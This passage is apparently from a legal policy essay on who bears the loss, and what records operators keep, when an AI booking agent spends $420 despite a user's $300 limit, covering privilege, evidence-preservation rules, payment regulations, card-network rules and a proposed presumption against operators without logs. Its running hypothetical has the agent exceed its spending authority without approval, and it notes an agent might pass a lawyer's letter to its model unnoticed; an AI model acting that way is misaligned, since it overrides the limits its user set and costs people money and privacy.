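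*Warner* is closer to Dana's situation because her dispute would be civil and she probably wouldn't hire a lawyer over $420. If she asked a chatbot how to argue her case, she could try to keep that conversation from the hotel. She could not use *Warner* to withhold the original booking chat, because she wrote it to arrange a trip. If she did both in one thread, she might have to hand over part of it and argue about the rest.

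Commentators disagree about how broadly *Heppner* applies. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* describes the defendant as giving up protection by typing privileged information into Claude. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) stresses that the court did not hold that using AI always forfeits protection. The Foundation's reading is closer to the opinion, in which Judge Rakoff found that the conversations had never been privileged and addressed waiver in a footnote. He also suggested that the result might differ if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude. The Foundation lists other open questions, including whether the result would change with a non-public AI tool or one with a different privacy policy.

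### Agents that handle legal or medical matters

The footnote could cause problems for anyone whose agent can read their email. Rakoff wrote that even if some of what Heppner typed was privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. An agent looking for a hotel confirmation might open a lawyer's letter and send the text to its model without the user noticing. A court might be more lenient then, because the user never decided to share the letter, but *Heppner* doesn't settle that question. Law firms can reduce the risk by negotiating confidentiality terms and directing how clients use the agent.

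The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, but it generally doesn't cover an app that a patient chooses independently. If the son's agent books his mother's hospital visits, the medical details in its trace may have less protection than the same details in the hospital's files.

Healthcare providers need a special contract before a supplier can handle patients' data for them. OpenAI's contract doesn't cover tasks that start automatically after an event, such as a new email, so its *ChatGPT Work and Codex* tells healthcare customers not to use patient data in those tasks. A clinic therefore could not use that feature to have an agent answer patients' messages as they arrive.

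### Keeping less for longer

Operators could avoid much of the conflict by keeping a short action log for years and deleting the full trace much sooner. For the disputed booking, the log would need only the payment details, the $300 limit, and any approval request and reply. Anthropic already treats some safety data this way, keeping flagged chats for up to two years and the scores its safety systems gave them for up to seven.

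The short log should last as long as the payment record. The trace should last at least until the customer has had a fair chance to complain, and 30 days is too short for that. For travel, the period should start when the trip ends, because some problems appear only once the family has arrived. Even a short entry such as "cancer clinic, $420" can be sensitive. Operators would need to restrict who can read the short log and avoid recording more about a purchase than a dispute would require.

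Dana should still be able to delete the trace. Letting her delete the short log too would be riskier, because the hotel, the operator, or a person whose money the user was spending may need it. An operator could ask her to confirm separately that she wants to delete the log, and refuse while anyone could still bring a claim.

Operators could also give principals their own copies. An automatic download after each task would protect Dana if the operator went bankrupt or closed her account. The hotel might suspect her of editing the file, but the operator could publish a fingerprint of the original to check it against. The operator would still have its own copy, however. OpenAI warns that it may store messages and task context in the cloud even when ChatGPT Work runs on the user's computer. Many people would also lose the file or forget to back it up, so the operator should still keep the short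 log.

A dispute should also stop the deletion of the records it concerns. When Dana complained about the $420, the operator would preserve every record with that task's reference, including a chat she had deleted the week before if a copy still existed. The hotel and the card company could request the same hold, but this would not entitle them to read the records. The hold should end when the dispute does, or after a fixed period if nobody pursues the claim.

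Business customers can accidentally undermine such a hold. When an Enterprise customer shortens its retention period for Claude, Anthropic schedules the older data for permanent deletion as soon as the customer saves the change. Courts can penalise parties that destroy evidence, but penalties don't restore it, so software that blocked the change for disputed tasks would be more useful.

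## Who loses when the records are missing?

Suppose the operator has lost its log of the $420 booking and the chat that would show whether Dana approved it. Dana says the agent never asked, and the operator says it did. The court can't find out who is right but still has to decide the case, so it rules against whoever has the burden of proof, meaning the job of persuading the court. Dana loses if she must prove that the agent never asked, and the operator loses if it must prove that she approved.

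The burden of proof also affects whether operators keep logs at all. Imagine an operator whose customers dispute 1,000 bookings of $420 in a year, and suppose the agent skipped the approval in half of them. If every dispute goes to a decision and only the log can prove either side's case, the operator pays these amounts:

| Who has the burden of proof? | Operator has the logs | Operator has no logs |
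|---|---|---|
| The customer | $210,000 | $0 |
| The operator | $210,000 | $420,000 |

When customers have the burden of proof, the operator saves $210,000 a year by not keeping logs. A law requiring logs would change that only if the operator expected to pay more than that in fines. When the operator has the burden, missing logs cost it an extra $210,000, so it has a reason to keep them even if no regulator checks. Most people wouldn't pursue a $420 claim, which makes the amounts smaller but doesn't reverse the incentive.

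In *When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong*, an analysis of these disputes, the law firm FBT Gibbons expects the party with the better record to control even how the dispute is framed. That party is now usually the operator.

### Lost evidence in a US lawsuit

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure deals with electronic evidence that a party to a federal lawsuit has lost. According to *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement* (Allman, 2024), the current version took effect on 1 December 2015 to give federal courts a single standard. The rule applies only if the party should have preserved the evidence for a lawsuit that had begun or that it anticipated, the party failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the evidence cannot be restored or replaced.

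Dana might fail at this stage. If the operator deletes logs after 30 days, its record of a booking on 3 June disappears on 3 July. If she first complains on 10 July, the operator probably had no reason to expect a lawsuit when it deleted the log, so the rule doesn't apply. If she threatens to sue on 20 June and the operator leaves the automatic deletion running, the rule probably applies.

If the loss hurt Dana's case, the judge could then order measures no greater than needed to repair the harm. Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* describes a case in which a defendant failed to preserve text messages. The court awarded the plaintiff legal fees and let both sides argue to the jury about what the loss meant, but it did not tell the jury to assume the lost messages were unfavorable to the defendant.

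A judge can presume that the log was unfavourable to the operator, or decide the whole case against the operator, only after finding that it "acted with the intent to deprive" Dana of the evidence. Gross negligence is not enough, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland confirmed in *Fowler v. Tenth Planet, Inc*. An engineer who forgot to switch off a clean-up program had no such intent. If the operator did intend to deprive Dana of the log, it is unlikely to have put that in writing.

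The drafters chose this standard to reject earlier cases that allowed an adverse inference for negligence, according to their official note, as quoted by the legal software company Logikcull. They reasoned that carelessly lost information might have helped either side. That argument is good for a stray email whose importance nobody could have predicted, but weaker for an action log, because the operator knows that customers will dispute purchases and that the log will settle many of those disputes. Trust law already lets a court resolve doubts against a trustee who kept poor records, without proof of bad intent.

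A $420 dispute wouldn't reach a federal court, so a small claims judge would decide under state law how the missing log affects the case. Rule 37(e), which applies in federal court, matters more to a business whose agent spent $420,000 without approval.

### What a bank must prove

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, gives consumers a much better starting position. It covers debit cards and electronic transfers from a bank account. In a case about a consumer's liability for an unauthorised transfer, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorised. If it can't, the consumer's share of the loss is normally at most $50, so Dana would get back at least $370 of the $420. (She could lose more if she was slow to report a stolen card or a suspicious entry on her statement.)

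With the log gone, neither Dana nor the bank could prove whether she had approved the room, but the bank may not need that proof to win. Regulation E, which implements the Act, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that somebody other than the consumer initiates without actual authority. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave access to the account, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's authority has ended. The bank could argue that Dana gave the operator her card details, so whatever the operator then bought was authorised, even if it ignored her $300 limit.

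Dana might reply that the exclusion can't apply because software is not a "person". That could make things worse for her, because if the agent is only her tool, then arguably she initiated the transfer herself and it was never unauthorised.

Her better argument is that she authorised bookings up to $300 and nothing above that without her approval, so the agent had no actual authority for this one. *When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong* treats the question as open. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation E, has not addressed the problem directly, but concludes that current interpretation probably makes such a payment authorised. That conclusion fits the regulation's wording better, because the exclusion makes a consumer who lends a card to a friend bear the risk that the friend overspends, and an operator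 that overspends looks much like that friend.

The Act also treats an "incorrect" transfer as an error that the bank must investigate, according to the U.S. Code. That probably wouldn't help either, since the bank moved the exact amount it was instructed to move. If Dana had paid $1,000 into a balance held by the operator, the only transfer from her bank account would be one she made on purpose.

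Credit cards come under different rules, but the result may be similar. Under Regulation Z, a charge is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. An operator with Dana's card details and her instruction to book a trip would appear to have authority, even if she had privately set a limit.

The bank can therefore win by showing that Dana connected her card to the agent. It doesn't need the approval record, so this burden of proof gives nobody a reason to keep one.

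### The EU's presumption of defect

If Dana lived in the EU, she might look to the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. A claimant normally has to prove the product was defective, she suffered damage and the defect caused it. But if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the defendant doesn't disclose it, the court must presume the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise.

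This is close to what Dana needs. She wouldn't have to prove why the operator withheld its log. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate. The court has to consider trade secrets, but it can order measures to keep them confidential. It can also require the operator to present the evidence in an easy-to-understand form, which would be useful with a long trace.

The Directive doesn't cover Dana's loss, because the agent only spent too much of her money. It compensates people for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes, so it could have applied if the agent had deleted her family photographs. A product is also defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and booking an expensive hotel room doesn't make the agent unsafe.

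The Directive requires disclosure only of evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so an operator that has deleted its log can say it has nothing to disclose. It might then escape the presumption it would have faced if it had kept the log and refused to hand it over. The Directive partly makes up for this by also requiring courts to presume a defect when a claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving one. But the claimant must still show that a defect is likely, which is hard without the log.

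EU countries can't give consumers more protection than the Directive does within its scope. They can still have separate liability rules for other kinds of loss, so a national legislature could adopt a similar presumption for money an agent spends without permission.

### How card networks treat agents' purchases

Dana would probably complain to her card company before she considered suing anyone. The card company can take the $420 back from the hotel through a chargeback. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that the merchant ultimately bears the loss unless it has enough evidence that the cardholder authorised the payment. The hotel has an order, but the operator had the only record of any approval. If that record is gone, the hotel may lose the $420 because the operator kept poor records.

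The result can change if the agent takes part in a card network's programme for agents, and who pays may then depend on how Dana words her complaint. If she claims fraud, the bank that issued her card typically bears the loss, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) by Chargeflow, which sells software for fighting chargebacks. If she accepts that the agent acted for her but complains that it booked the wrong room, the hotel bears the loss unless it can show that the booking matched her instructions.

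Visa's rules of 24 October 2026, as Chargeflow describes them, require a registered agent to buy only within the criteria the cardholder set. They also require an order confirmation that stays available for at least 120 days. But rule 4.1.23.10 makes the cardholder responsible for anything the agent's provider does, as if she had made the payment herself. If Dana's bank applied that literally, she would have to pay for the room even if the log proved that the agent had ignored her. Visa has no separate procedure for disputes about agents and gives banks no guidance on how much weight to give the rule. Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents when FBT Gibbons reviewed them.

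The operator doesn't have to pay in any of these cases. Chargeflow found no card rule that makes the company behind an agent liable for a disputed purchase, although Visa can expel a provider from its programme. Under OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet, which launched on 13 November 2026, the company may share its records of a purchase but doesn't decide or fund chargebacks unless the law requires it to. Wallet users confirm the merchant, items and amount of each purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID, which makes an approval hard to dispute.

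American Express' *The next generation of commerce* outlines a more generous arrangement. The company announced in April 2026 that it would "in the future" protect US credit card customers from errors by registered agents. If a purchase differed from what the customer had approved, American Express would cover the full price and other reasonable charges, but the customer would first have to try to return it. The company could refuse claims that depend on vague instructions, such as a request for the "best" hotel, but Dana's $300 limit is specific enough to qualify.

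The protection applies only after the agent sends the customer's approved instructions to American Express. The operator could then lose its log without harming Dana, because the card company would already have a copy of her limit. But if the operator never sent the instructions, Dana would have no protection. American Express should then make the operator pay, since only the operator could have sent them.

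Some agents don't pay by card. FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a system that lets agents pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value. These payments settle instantly, and customers have no right to a chargeback. If Dana's agent had paid the hotel this way, she would have had to ask the hotel or the operator for her money back.

### Courts and regulators

No court seems to have decided yet who pays when an AI agent makes a purchase against its user's instructions. Patel describes the closest US case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, in *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction*. In March 2026 a federal court issued a preliminary injunction after finding that Perplexity's shopping agent may have broken federal hacking law, because Amazon had forbidden it to enter the site, even though users had authorised it. The case concerned access to the site, not a disputed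 charge.

British authorities are right to ask whether payment rules suit AI agents. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority said it would consider whether payments by agents require new rules, according to Payment Expert (2026). In July the Treasury asked whether existing rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments are still appropriate when an agent pays, as Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom consultation on modernisation of payments regulation* (2026) reports. Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons calls the core issue "determining when a payment effected by agentic AI exceeds authority given by the payer". The consultation closed on 6 October, and the Treasury had not published a response by 16 November, according to Chargeflow.

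On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act with an article on agents that make contracts for consumers. When people first used such an agent, they would choose whether to confirm every contract, none, or only some, such as those above a maximum price. Dana's $300 rule would fit the last option. As Chargeflow describes it, the proposal doesn't determine who bears the loss from a chargeback, but it would require operators to ask for the limit that later disputes depend on.

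### Should an operator lose if it has no log?

A legislature could apply the useful part of the EU rule to disputes over money. Dana would have to show that the agent made the booking and give a plausible account of the limit she had set. The operator would then have to produce its log of the limit, the payment, the approval request and her answer. If it didn't, even because it had lost or deleted the log, the court would presume that Dana had not approved the booking. The operator could rebut this with other evidence, such as a copy of her approval that the booking site received under a system of linked records.

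This would put the loss on the company that could have prevented the uncertainty. A chargeback can instead make the hotel pay when the operator's records are missing, and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act puts the burden of proof on a bank that never saw Dana's instructions.

The presumption would settle only one fact. Dana would still need a legal claim against the operator, and if her family had used the room, she might recover only part of its price. The operator's terms could also cap her claim at $100 or require her to accept the operator's account of events. The Product Liability Directive bars companies from using contracts to limit their liability to injured people, and a rule for agents would need a similar ban.

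Small operators could reasonably object that one failed server might expose them to hundreds of claims. A defence for honest failures would answer this, as long as the operator has to prove the failure. A general exemption for small firms would be a mistake, because many agents will come from start-ups and their customers need records just as much. The Product Liability Directive has a better approach, which lets a large manufacturer agree not to recover its costs from a small software supplier but still allows the injured person to claim. But no presumption will help Dana if the operator is bankrupt.

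False claims are a more serious problem. In February, Chargebacks911 (2026) warned merchants about customers who say "I didn't buy that, my AI did". It sells chargeback prevention, so it has an interest in alarming merchants. Chargeflow says no public source gives a dispute rate for agents' purchases. Even so, a customer who heard that an operator had lost its logs for 3 June might be tempted to deny approving anything that day, and would have a good chance of a refund.

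An operator with complete logs can easily defeat such claims, so dishonest customers benefit from the presumption mainly when the operator's records are incomplete. The presumption should not apply if the customer specifically asked the operator to delete the relevant log. A default setting that deletes everything after 30 days shouldn't count as such a request, or every operator would adopt one. Customers should also have to complain within a fixed period, perhaps 120 days from the end of the trip, the same number of days for which Visa requires an order confirmation.

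A deadline would also limit over-collection. If any missing file could lose them a case, operators would hoard files, as securities firms hoard messages. Under the Product Liability Directive, people have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and their right to compensation can last for ten years. An operator that feared a presumption for that long might keep every prompt and screenshot.

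The presumption should therefore apply only to the short log. Extending it to the agent's reasons for choosing one purchase over another would force operators to store the most private part of the trace. There is still a case for keeping those reasons, because FBT Gibbons expects them to be decisive in many disputes. But if Dana complained that the hotel was a bad choice, she would have to prove it without the presumption.

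The presumption also gives operators more reason to forge logs. An operator that would lose with no log could win by writing "approval requested: yes" after Dana complained. A log should therefore count only if the operator can show that nobody has changed it since the booking, for example by matching it to a digital fingerprint on the receipt Dana received that day.
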